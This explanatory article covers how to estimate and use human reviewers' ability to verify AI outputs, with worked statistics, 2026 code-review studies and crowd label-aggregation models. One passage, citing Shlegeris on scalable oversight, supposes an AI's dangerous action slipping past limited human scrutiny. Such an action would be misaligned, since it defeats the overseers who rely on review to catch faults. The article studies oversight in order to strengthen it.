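# Estimating what human reviewers can verify before assigning them AI outputs to check

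## What a human reviewer's verification capacity is

Human review of AI outputs means asking people to judge whether an AI system's output is correct, safe or good. Developers rely on it when they train and test a model, and users rely on it when they decide whether to act on the model's output. The reviewer is the person who judges, whom some writers call the "overseer". An item is one AI output, or part of one, that a reviewer judges. Some reviewers are specialists, such as doctors or senior engineers. Many others are crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks online and usually have no specialist training.

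Every reviewer can judge some items reliably and others hardly better than by guessing, and whoever assigns the work often cannot tell which. The designers of an oversight pipeline (the people, tools and rules through which outputs pass before anyone relies on them) could estimate in advance how well each reviewer can verify each item, and assign the work accordingly. Such estimates cost money and can be wrong, so it helps to define exactly what is being estimated.

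### Where people review AI outputs

During training, reviewers often see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. In training from human feedback, developers use these preference ratings to adjust a model toward outputs that people rate highly, often through a reward model, a second model that predicts the ratings. A reviewer's mistake affects more than the answers being compared, because the model learns from it. In evaluation, reviewers grade answers so that developers can measure how capable or dangerous a model is. A mistake there distorts the score but doesn't change the model.

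Other reviews happen after release. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, running commands and changing files as it goes. Its user may have to approve a risky step before the agent takes it, and a wrong approval takes effect immediately. One person may also be watching several agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that more than 10% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who hand over at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

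Code review predates AI agents. A colleague reads a programmer's proposed change, known as a pull request, before it enters the shared code. AI agents now write many of these changes. Most of the recent measurements of review at work come from programming because software firms log every submission, comment and approval.

### A definition, and why accuracy alone misleads

Verification capacity is how likely a given reviewer is to reach the right verdict on a given item, with the time available and in their present state. In symbols, for reviewer *r*, item *i*, time *t* and state *s*:

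*C*(*r*, *i*, *t*, *s*) = P(right verdict | *r*, *i*, *t*, *s*)

Verification capacity depends on all four terms, so it is not a fixed trait of a person. The same engineer may judge a database change well and a cryptographic one badly, and may judge either worse when tired. The item includes the evidence that comes with it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a reviewer can look ineffective because the interface hid what they needed to see.

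Scoring reviewers also requires a reference label, which is the verdict that counts as correct for an item. It usually comes from experts or from a mechanical check, such as running a program against tests. To measure a reviewer, the organiser mixes test questions, which are items with known reference labels, into the ordinary work. If the experts gave an item the wrong label, a reviewer who judged it correctly will be scored as wrong.

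A reviewer can make two kinds of error, which a single probability of being correct doesn't distinguish. A false acceptance passes a faulty item, and a false alarm rejects a sound one. The catch rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of faulty items that the reviewer rejects. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, a reviewer who approves everything is correct on 95% of the outputs, while one who catches 80% of the faults and raises false alarms on 10% of the sound items is correct on 89.5%.

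| | Approves everything | Catches 80%, with 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items rejected | 0 | 40 |
| Faulty items approved | 50 | 10 |
| Sound items rejected | 0 | 95 |
| Sound items approved | 950 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 89.5% |

The first reviewer, who read nothing, has the higher accuracy. If *p* is the share of faulty items, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then accuracy is *pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*). When *p* is small, accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how many of the sound items the reviewer passes. The careful reviewer here is more accurate than the first only when more than one item in nine is faulty.

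The careful reviewer reduces the fault rate in approved work from 5% to about 1.2% (10 faults among 865 items), but also sends back 95 sound items. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which accuracy figures don't measure. Leaving aside the reviewer's wages, the careful reviewer is worth having if a false acceptance does more than about 2.4 times the harm of a false alarm (95 false alarms divided by 40 caught faults). A security hole clearly meets that threshold, but a typing error in an internal memo may not.

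The share of faults also varies with where the items come from. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares five coding agents by how often projects later undid their changes. The odds of a change being undone ranged from half those of a common baseline for the best agent to 1.31 times the baseline for the worst. A reviewer's accuracy could shift when they move from one agent's work to another's, even if they read code just as well as before.

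A reviewer's catch rate is hard to measure when faults are rare. Jarmak gives an example for automated graders that applies equally to people. A sample that mirrors ordinary work may contain only two defects, so a single miss changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. To measure a reviewer's catch rate, an organiser has to add faulty items on purpose.

Reviewers also differ in whether they know when they are guessing. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. For example, about 70% of the verdicts that a well-calibrated reviewer holds with 70% confidence are right. Calibration matters for assignment because a reviewer who recognises the limits of their knowledge can pass an item on. Over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer or advice when it is wrong, lowers the catch rate for the errors that the review is meant to find.

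### Too little time and too little ability

A reviewer may miss a fault because they had no time to look for it, or because they would not have recognised it however long they looked. The two failures look identical in the reviewer's verdicts but have different remedies, and much of the argument over how to organise review depends on which is more common.

Scalable oversight is the search for techniques that let people assess an AI's actions even when the AI is very smart and knowledgeable. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argues that cases where an AI takes too many actions for people to investigate each one thoroughly are more central than the cases usually discussed, where actions are too subtle for any human to understand. People could eventually understand any one of these many actions with enough investigation.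 The amount of oversight available per action therefore determines how subtle a fault reviewers can find.

If a team has 40 hours a week for review and each item takes 30 minutes to check properly, the team can check 80 items a week. If 400 arrive, the team must either leave 320 unread or spend only six minutes on each, and its verdicts will be poor even if every reviewer is competent.

Shlegeris adds that delay is a separate problem from volume. A team may produce enough verdicts over a month and still deliver each one too late, while an agent sits idle or a model continues training without it.

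Ability limits capacity differently from time. We can think of capacity as a curve that rises with the time spent on an item and eventually flattens. A reviewer who is short of time stops while the curve is still rising, so another hour would help, whereas for a reviewer who lacks ability the curve has already flattened at a low level. Years of study could raise that level, so the practical test is whether any number of hours that an employer would really assign to the item would make the verdict much better than a guess. A reviewer does not need to be able to do the work to judge it. As a participant in the discussion under Shlegeris's post explains, the reviewer needs to know how good the given answer is but does not need to know the best one.

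The quantitative view concerns what people could do with an AI project's entire budget. Shlegeris finds it implausible that a dangerous action by a system not much smarter than humans would escape that much scrutiny, and quite plausible that it would escape the scrutiny anyone is likely to pay for. This seems right, but it leaves out differences between reviewers. A pipeline assigns each item to a particular person, who may never find a fault that a colleague would find in ten minutes. Choosing the right reviewer helps in that case, but it helps much less when nobody on the staff could find the fault. Researchers study this harder problem through sandwiching, an experiment in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts score the result.

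### Why the question presses in 2026

In *Agentic Code Review*, software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) writes that review used to keep pace because senior engineers happened to read code faster than juniors could write it. Agents now produce a thousand lines in seconds, while people read no faster than before. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for engineers, that in January 2026 managers began to describe review as the new bottleneck.

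The best measurements come from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They used records from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows firms what their engineers are working on, to compare early adopters of AI tools with firms that adopted them later or never. In the August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. The number of completed tasks did not rise by a statistically significant amount, and Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. They attribute the shortfall to review, which took longer, involved more comments and led to revision requests for a larger share of changes.

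Chen and Stratton's revised paper of 14 November 2026 covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers, and Woodruff (2026) reports its estimates in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Pull requests rose by 35.7%, the time from submission to approval by 56.1%, and completed tasks by 13.7%, a result of borderline significance. The 13.7% figure is above the bound in the August version, so the size of the gain remains unsettled, but in both versions finished work grows far less than code does. Firms also shifted labour from coding to review, with labour spent on review up an estimated 43.4% and labour spent on coding down an estimated 22.7%.

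According to the revision, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Firms therefore already match reviewers to items, using familiarity as a rough stand-in for verification capacity. Woodruff concludes that a firm cannot fix a shortage of review simply by hiring, because the supply of review depends on how many people understand each part of the system.

It is harder to tell whether reviewers' verdicts got worse. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, and Woodruff infers that reviewers are catching the additional faults and sending them back. That is a reasonable reading, but the number of reported bugs does not show what share of faults reviewers catch. Nobody knows how many faults the changes contained, users report only the faults they notice, and the paper has no data on outages. Woodruff also suspects that firms that pay for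 engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

In open-source software, volunteers do much of the reviewing. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 projects before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same change appeared among 228 developers in projects without agents, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. Agents may not be the cause, but their output still gets these hastier reviews.

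Engineers report trouble understanding AI-written changes as well as finding time to review them. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*, describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for the software industry. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so could benefit from findings that human review is overloaded. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software for 45% of respondents. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge what a change might break elsewhere. Another question found that 68% think reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. The survey collected opinions and did not test respondents on faulty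 code. Still, the last two answers describe problems that more review time alone would not fix.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem from software to the whole economy. In their model, computing power steadily lowers the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because it depends on human time and experience. As the gap widens, agents can do more and more work that people cannot afford to check. They argue that this explains why chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first, since a person can verify each in seconds. They expect competition to push firms into releasing unverified work once checking becomes expensive.

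The argument is theoretical and depends on verification staying expensive, though the paper also recommends investing in tools that would make it cheaper. Its term for the scarce resource, "human verification bandwidth", covers both hours and expertise, which a manager drawing up a review rota has to treat separately.

### Three rival answers

Suppose that half of the 50 faulty outputs in the earlier example are medical and half are in software. One reviewer catches 90% of medical faults and 30% of software faults, and a second catches 30% of medical faults and 90% of software faults. If items are assigned at random, the two will catch about 30 faults. If each item goes to the reviewer who is better in that field, they will catch 45 in the same number of hours. This gain is the reason to estimate verification capacity and match reviewers to items. There is no gain if the two reviewers are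 equally good in each field, and if the estimates are reversed, they will catch only 15 faults.

A second school would spend the money on more reviewers and treat them as interchangeable. Suppose three people each catch 80% of faults with 10% false alarms, all three judge every item, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the group catches about 45 of the 50 faults, and its false alarms fall from 95 to about 27. No one has to estimate any individual reviewer's ability. However, this takes three times the hours when firms are already short of them, and the gain depends heavily on independence, because reviewers who all lack the same piece of knowledge will miss the same fault.

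The remaining approach is to change what reaches reviewers, by making outputs easier to check and automating the rest. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) proposes that firms bind their agents to written specifications, so that reviewers receive less code with fewer defects, and it treats automated checks and AI-assisted review as equally important. Osmani already has agents sort the queue of incoming changes. A CodeRabbit executive told Kerner that most low-risk changes at the company ship without human review. A more refined version, called learning to defer, trains a system to decide which items to judge itself and which to pass to a person. Its designers hope for complementarity, where a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone.

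Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI produces false confidence, because the checker may share the blind spots of the system it checks. Yet 47% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said that their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. The temptation to rely on AI review more is strong, because in Chen and Stratton's simulations, as Woodruff reports them, software output grows by 57.8% by 2031 if review keeps its present pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding. A manager can shorten approval times by keeping changes small and improving the tests, or by letting more code through unread. Both can produce the same approval times, but reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when more code goes unread.

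## Estimating a reviewer's accuracy from past verdicts

The most direct way to learn how well someone reviews is to count their mistakes on test questions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes this as common practice. Organisers typically don't tell reviewers which items are test questions. The drawback is that a useful estimate takes many of them.

### What test questions cost

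Suppose a reviewer is right about 80% of the time, and an organiser wants to know that figure to within 5 percentage points, with the usual 95% confidence. If *A* is the accuracy and *m* the margin of error, the number of test questions is

*n* = 1.96² × *A*(1 − *A*) / *m*² = 3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

At half an hour per question, that is 123 hours, or about three weeks for one reviewer. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

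A catch rate takes more work to estimate, because only faulty items count towards it. To measure a catch rate near 80% to within 5 points, the organiser needs about 246 faulty items. If 5% of ordinary items are faulty, someone has to establish the correct verdict on about 4,900 of them to find that many. Planting faults avoids this search, but planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

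| Test questions | Margin around 80% | Hours, at 30 minutes each | Ordinary items to search for that many faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 25 points | 5 | 200 |
| 32 | about 14 points | 16 | 640 |
| 100 | about 8 points | 50 | 2,000 |
| 246 | about 5 points | 123 | 4,920 |

In practice, organisers make do with the upper rows of the table. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb from research on tasks such as guessing a product's price: the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who provides 1,000 labels would get about 32. The paper also warns that workers notice and flag test questions when a small pool is reused. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulates choosing workers based on ten control questions each. With so few questions, the estimates are noisy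 enough to change which workers the organiser picks, so the paper's selection rule penalises workers whose scores are uncertain.

An estimated error rate also doesn't show how many verdicts it is based on. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence* (2014) compares a worker who gets one task in three wrong with another who gets ten in thirty wrong. The best estimate of the error rate is one third for both, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 6% to 79% for the first worker and from about 19% to 51% for the second. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (2014) notes that someone who dismisses good workers on too little evidence gets a bad reputation in the marketplace and finds it harder to recruit.

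Showing that a reviewer isn't guessing takes much less data than estimating their accuracy precisely. *Needle in a Haystack* (2022) describes a search for crowdworkers who could judge summaries reliably. Each task contained one document and four summaries and took about five minutes. A worker had to complete at least eight tasks before the researchers could distinguish their ratings from random noise. That is about forty minutes of work, which is too little to tell whether someone is right 70% or 80% of the time.

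He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, describe a 2023 pipeline on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. In it, 415 workers sorted sentence segments from 200 scientific abstracts by their role (background, method, finding and so on). The abstracts went out in four batches of 50, and a researcher labelled only ten per batch by hand. The average worker would have seen about one of these ten, or some 15 segments, in each batch. He and colleagues therefore measured how often each worker agreed with the majority, as well as each worker's accuracy on the hand-labelled abstracts. They read through the work of the 30 lowest scorers on each measure and barred those who seemed careless. Measuring agreement requires no reference labels, but using it to judge workers means assuming that the majority is right.

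### Learning from agreement: Dawid and Skene's model

Agreement between reviewers can help estimate each reviewer's error rates, even when nobody can look up the true answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered several doctors who take a patient's history and record different answers. They estimated the true answers and each doctor's error rates together.

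The model gives every reviewer a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often they return each verdict for each true state of an item. When the only verdicts are "faulty" and "sound", the matrix comes down to two numbers, the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The estimation then goes round in a loop:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional label.
2. Score every reviewer against the provisional labels, which gives each a provisional confusion matrix, and count how common faults appear to be.
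3. Use those figures to recalculate the probability that each item is faulty, giving more weight to reviewers whose verdicts separate faulty items from sound ones.
4. Return to step 2 with the new probabilities, and stop when the figures no longer change.

Statisticians call this procedure expectation-maximisation, and Dawid and Skene described it as "slow but sure". It commonly starts from the majority vote, but other starting points are possible.

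In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter work through the third step with numbers that are easy to adapt to review. Suppose 20% of items are faulty, and two reviewers reject an item while a third approves it.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Verdict | Effect on the odds of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Rejects | × 1.88 |
| B | 65% | 30% | Rejects | × 2.17 |
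| C | 90% | 20% | Approves | × 0.125 |

A rejection multiplies the odds of a fault by the reviewer's catch rate divided by their false alarm rate. An approval multiplies them by the share of faults the reviewer misses divided by the share of sound items they pass. The odds start at 0.25 (20% to 80%) and end at about 0.13, so the probability of a fault is 11%, and the item is probably sound even though most of the reviewers rejected it. This is partly because faults are rare, but even if half of all items were faulty, the probability would be only 34%, because C's approval outweighs the two rejections combined.

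When the loop returns to step 2, this item counts as 0.11 of a faulty item and 0.89 of a sound one. A's rejection of it adds 0.11 to A's count of caught faults and 0.89 to A's count of false alarms.

The method gives no weight to the verdicts of a reviewer who approves everything, even if that reviewer is right 95% of the time, because they approve faulty and sound items at the same rate. A reviewer who rejects too many items still contributes, because the model can correct for a consistent bias. Passonneau and Carpenter tested the approach on the meanings of 45 words in context, with up to 25 crowdworkers per sentence. They obtained labels with high estimated certainty for most sentences, at less than half the cost of the conventional method with trained annotators.

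All of this depends on reviewers making their mistakes independently once the true state of the item is fixed. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010), which extended the model to radiologists reading scans, says that this isn't true in general. Almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, for example, so their errors tend to fall on the same difficult scans.

### Adding the difficulty of the item

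Dawid and Skene's model gives a reviewer the same error rates on every item. Someone who drew easy items will therefore look better than an equally good colleague who drew hard ones. Designers of school and university tests met this problem long before crowdsourcing, and their answer was item response theory, which scores the test taker and the question at the same time. Its simplest form, the Rasch model of 1960, gives each reviewer an ability *a* and each item a difficulty *d*:

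P(right verdict) = σ(*a* − *d*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the reviewer has an even chance.

The original Rasch model works only when the correct answers are known. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues removed that requirement in *Whose Vote Should Count More* (2009). Their model, GLAD (Generative model of Labels, Abilities and Difficulties), estimates the labels, the reviewers and the items together, in a loop much like Dawid and Skene's. GLAD multiplies where Rasch subtracts. If *g* is the easiness of an item, always positive, then

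P(right verdict) = σ(*a* × *g*)

A reviewer of ability 1.5 is right 82% of the time on an ordinary item (easiness 1) and 57% of the time on a hard one (easiness 0.2).

Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on photographs of smiles, which crowdworkers labeled as showing real enjoyment or as merely social. The difference lies in a muscle around the eyes, and even certified experts find it hard to see. Twenty workers supplied 3,572 labels for 160 images, and two experts supplied the reference labels. GLAD agreed with the experts on 78.12% of the images, while majority vote agreed with them on 71.88%, a difference of ten images. Labeling every smile as social would have scored about 64%, so neither method did very well.

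In GLAD, as an item gets harder, *a* × *g* shrinks towards zero and the chance of a right verdict falls towards 50%, but for a reviewer of positive ability it never goes below 50%. GLAD therefore cannot represent items that mislead competent people, as many faults do. Most competent engineers will confidently approve code that looks correct but contains a subtle security hole, and their accuracy on such an item may be close to zero. The Rasch model can represent this. Under it, a reviewer of ability 1.5 facing an item of difficulty 3 is right only 18% of the time, while a specialist of ability 5 is right 88% of the time.

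The Rasch formula can describe a misleading item, but that isn't enough to identify one without reference labels. If nine reviewers approve an item and one rejects it, the item could be sound and easy and the dissenter careless, or the item could be faulty and misleading and the dissenter an expert. The formula is consistent with both explanations, and a fitting procedure that starts from the majority verdict will converge on the first.

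Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove a second limitation of GLAD in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*. Because GLAD gives each reviewer a single ability, it forces the reviewer's catch rate on faulty items to equal their pass rate on sound items of the same easiness. GLAD therefore assigns a 20% false alarm rate to a reviewer who catches 80% of faults, even if the true rate is 10%. It also overrates a reviewer who approves everything, since being right on 95% of ordinary items corresponds to an ability of about 2.9. Dawid and Skene's older model gives that reviewer's verdicts no weight.

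### Nine generalists against one specialist

Agreement-based estimation fails most seriously when most reviewers lack the knowledge needed to spot a fault. Suppose nine generalists and one cryptography specialist each judge the same 100 items. Seventy items are sound, and everyone passes them. Ten have obvious faults, which everyone catches. The other twenty have cryptographic faults, and the generalists approve these items while the specialist rejects them.

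Each of the nine generalists caught 10 of the 30 faults, or 33%, and the specialist caught all 30. The estimation starts from the majority verdict, which wrongly marks the 20 faulty cryptographic items as sound. Scored against those labels, the generalists appear perfect, and the specialist appears to have raised 20 false alarms on 90 sound items, a rate of 22%. In the next round, the generalists' verdicts therefore outweigh the specialist's, and the labels don't change. Starting from a different guess doesn't help, because the mistaken labels fit the ten reviewers' verdicts better than the true labels do. A manager who used the resulting scores to assign cryptographic code would give it to the generalists.

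Raykar and colleagues use almost the same case, in which novices who share an error outvote one true expert, to argue against majority voting. Their own method gives more weight to reviewers it rates highly, but it starts from the majority vote and assumes that reviewers err independently, so it can fail in the same way when the shared mistake is common enough.

Knowing the reviewers' true error rates solves only part of the problem. Suppose the organiser has learned from test questions that the generalists catch 33% of faults and never raise a false alarm, while the specialist catches every fault and raises false alarms on 1% of sound items. Dawid and Skene's formula then gives only a 53% probability that a disputed item is faulty, because it treats the nine approvals as independent evidence when they all come from the same gap in knowledge. Counting the nine approvals as one would raise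 the probability to 97%.

An organiser who knows something in advance can make two adjustments. Whitehill and colleagues let the user fix the labels of items whose true labels are known, which raises the estimated ability of reviewers who get those items right. Raykar and colleagues let the user start by trusting a particular expert more. The first requires test questions that contain the specialised fault, and the second requires knowing who the specialist is. Both use knowledge from outside the group that the verdicts alone cannot supply.

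A later model, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), addresses carelessness instead. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* to identify crowdworkers who click quickly to maximise their pay. In the model, a worker either gives the true label or "spams", picking a label by a personal habit unrelated to the item, such as always choosing the first option. MACE estimates how often each worker is not spamming.

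On three sets of language tasks with expert labels, the best version of MACE produced trust scores that correlated with workers' true accuracy at 0.90 or 0.91. For simple agreement with other workers, the correlation was between 0.73 and 0.81. Hovy and colleagues also point out that removing the worker who agrees least with the others always raises average agreement, so an organiser using this measure has no clear point to stop removing people until only one worker remains.

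The improvement in the labels themselves was smaller. MACE labelled 93% of items correctly in one task, against 90% for the majority vote, and 94% against 93% in the second. The two methods tied at 99% in the third. MACE also assumes that anyone who tries will be right, which Hovy and colleagues concede is unrealistic. It suits simple labelling, where most errors come from haste. It has no category for a conscientious engineer who can't recognise a cryptographic fault, because it counts every mistake as spamming.

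### Reviewers with no record

A new reviewer has no past verdicts. The usual substitutes listed in *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* are a qualification test before the work begins and personal characteristics such as experience or background. Statistical models start from a prior, a starting belief that the reviewer's verdicts gradually replace. Raykar and colleagues use a prior that works like a set of imaginary earlier verdicts. If the organiser starts a newcomer with eight right out of ten, and the newcomer then gets three real test questions right, the estimate is 11 out of 13, or 85%. Without the prior it would be 100%. The GLAD model gives a newcomer a default ability of 1, which means a 73% chance of judging an ordinary item correctly.

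Priors describe the average newcomer, so they are little help in telling one newcomer from another. They also don't capture how a reviewer's ability later changes with fatigue and practice, and every model so far treats that ability as fixed.

Agreement also can't be used to score verdicts on items that only one person has judged, as in most code review. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, note that the models of Dawid and Skene and of Whitehill and colleagues perform poorly when items have few labels. They train a classifier, a program that predicts an item's label from its content, and treat its prediction as one more opinion. A reviewer's score then depends on how often they agree with the consensus and on the probability that the classifier and the other reviewers together assign to their verdicts. This method can score a verdict on an item no colleague has judged, because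 the classifier was trained on similar items. But in their experiments, Goh and colleagues trained the classifier on majority verdicts, so it would have learned any mistake that most reviewers shared.

### Item-response models in 2026

In *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the classical formulas work when nobody knows the answers. They fitted the Rasch model and two extensions of it. The first adds a "discrimination" parameter, which measures how sharply an item separates strong reviewers from weak ones. The second adds the chance of guessing right. All six datasets have reference labels, which the models did not see.

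| Dataset | Task | Reviewers | Items | Labels per item | Average reviewer's accuracy | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | Lookalike animals | 20 | 10,484 | 5.0 | 66% | 81% |
| MusicGenres | Genre of a music clip | 44 | 700 | 4.2 | 73% | 70% |
| RTE | Whether one sentence implies another | 164 | 560 | 10.0 | 84% | 89% |
| SentimentPolarity | Tone of film reviews | 203 | 4,999 | 5.6 | 77% | 89% |
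| CIFAR10H | Small photographs | 2,571 | 10,000 | 51.4 | 95% | 99% |
| CIFAR10N | Small photographs | 747 | 50,000 | 3.0 | 82% | 91% |

To test their estimates, Wullschleger and colleagues fitted each model again with the true labels. Reviewers' estimated abilities correlated closely between the two fits on every dataset except CIFAR10N, which has only three labels per image. The difficulty estimates were less precise, and the chance of guessing right was the hardest to estimate. This supports using the estimates to rank reviewers when true labels are unavailable. It is weaker evidence about reviewers' actual accuracy, because the correlation would stay high even if the model overrated everyone by the same amount.

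The models also produced the labels with the highest F1 scores on four of the six datasets, though by small margins. F1 combines the share of true cases found with the share of flagged cases that are true.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a classifier and an item-response model together, so that an item's content could shift its estimated difficulty. Evidence about one item can then inform the estimates for similar items. Classifiers from the simplest version had higher F1 scores than those trained on majority verdicts, but their confidence scores appeared to match their accuracy less well. None of the methods tested, old or new, significantly improved both F1 and calibration over majority verdicts. Wullschleger and colleagues also warn that a reviewer may get a low ability score for holding a valid minority view, which reflects values rather than skill.

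### Models for rare faults

None of those six datasets resembles a queue in which one item in twenty is faulty. Singer and colleagues developed CC-Rasch (Class-Conditional Rasch) with such queues in mind, because the most important labels in inspection work are also the rarest. The model gives every reviewer a separate ability for each kind of item and every item a separate difficulty for each possible true state. One reviewer can therefore be good at passing sound items and poor at catching faults, as in Dawid and Skene's model, but CC-Rasch also accounts for item difficulty.

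Singer and colleagues compared CC-Rasch with older methods on 27 real datasets, 16 with two possible labels and 11 with more. On the two-label datasets, CC-Rasch correctly identified an average of 85.9% of items in the rarer class, compared with 81.1% for Dawid and Skene's model, 73.2% for the majority vote and 72.0% for GLAD. PLAT, an earlier method designed for rare classes, matched CC-Rasch on the rarer class but was less accurate over the two classes together.

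The gain often comes with more false alarms. On a set of product comparisons where about one item in eight was rare, CC-Rasch found 82.5% of the rare items and Dawid and Skene's model found 64.0%, but CC-Rasch's F1, averaged over both classes, was lower, at 0.71 versus 0.84. The most imbalanced dataset, with 19 common items for every rare one, matches the 5% fault rate used above. There CC-Rasch found 80% of the rare items, the same share as the majority vote, and had a lower F1. The scores on that dataset are all multiples of one fifth, which suggests that it contains only about five rare items, too few to support a conclusion either way.

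Singer and colleagues also compared CC-Rasch with methods that learn each reviewer's accuracy from test questions. On balanced datasets, a vote weighted by test scores did as well as CC-Rasch or better. As one class became rarer, CC-Rasch became the better method for finding it, although it used no reference labels. They attribute this to how CC-Rasch handles difficulty. It probably also helps that randomly chosen test questions include few items from the rare class, which gives the other methods little to learn from.

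CC-Rasch still assumes that reviewers err independently, and it separates abilities by verdict, not by subject. In the cryptographic fault example, it would provide no more basis than the older models for believing the specialist. Singer and colleagues prove that a large crowd's majority vote is sure to find the rare class if a certain condition holds. When specialists recognise a rare fault at least 90% of the time and everyone else nearly always misses it, that condition requires specialists to make up more than 56% of the crowd, but in the example they make up 10%.

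## Expertise and the errors that non-specialists miss

An organiser can rarely tell from verdicts alone who the specialist is, so they usually have to choose the kind of reviewer before any verdicts arrive. Every participant in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) described the choice between experts, crowdworkers and AI as the biggest decision in managing the people who label data. Experts are scarce and expensive, so organisers need to know when several cheaper people can do an expert's job.

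### Where a crowd matches an expert

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) took five language tasks that experts had already labelled and had ten Mechanical Turk workers label each item.

In the emotion task, crowdworkers scored 100 news headlines for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and for how positive they were overall. Their 7,000 labels cost two dollars in total. Six experts had scored the same headlines. Snow and colleagues measured how closely one expert's scores correlated with those of the other five, then averaged the scores of more and more crowdworkers until the group matched the experts equally well. This took four crowdworkers on average. Two were enough for anger, disgust or sadness, but joy took seven and surprise nine. For fear, ten crowdworkers still fell slightly short of one expert, with a correlation of 0.689 against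 0.711.

| Task | Ten crowdworkers together | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion in headlines | Correlation of 0.69 with experts | 0.60 for a single expert |
| Similarity of two words | Correlation of 0.952 with earlier ratings | 0.958 for ten people in a previous study |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 89.7% correct | Experts agreed on 91% to 96% |
| Which of two events came first | 94% correct | No comparable expert figure |
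| Which meaning of "president" applies | 99.4% correct | No comparable expert figure |

Only the emotion task shows how many crowdworkers it takes to match one expert. When judging whether one sentence implies another, ten crowdworkers came close to expert level but didn't reach it. When labeling the meaning of the word "president", the crowd disagreed with the reference label on one of 177 examples, by nine votes to one. The crowd was right, because an expert had marked the president of Egypt as the head of a company.

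Snow and colleagues chose tasks that they expected non-experts to find natural and easy to learn. Anyone who reads English well has the knowledge these tasks need, so most errors come from haste or personal quirks. Combining several people's answers tends to cancel these errors out.

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German-speaking crowdworkers labelled hate speech on TikTok, and an expert relabelled 120 of the items without seeing the crowdworkers' labels. The expert agreed with the majority on 88.3% of these items, and on 96.3% of those where the crowdworkers had been unanimous. Unanimity is a good sign when all the reviewers understand the material, but reviewers who don't can also agree on a wrong answer, as the nine generalists did when they approved the faulty cryptographic code in the earlier example.

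### Why voting helps only above chance

Suppose five reviewers judge an item independently and each has a probability *p* of being right. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If *p* is 60%, the three terms are about 34.6%, 25.9% and 7.8%, which add up to 68%. If *p* is 40%, the total is 32%, so the group does worse than any of its members. Adding more people makes the group more accurate if *p* is above 50% and less accurate if it is below 50%.

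| Reviewers voting | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, in what is now called the jury theorem. With two possible verdicts, the dividing line is 50%. With more options, the most popular answer can be right even if fewer than half the voters chose it, as long as the wrong votes are spread over several answers.

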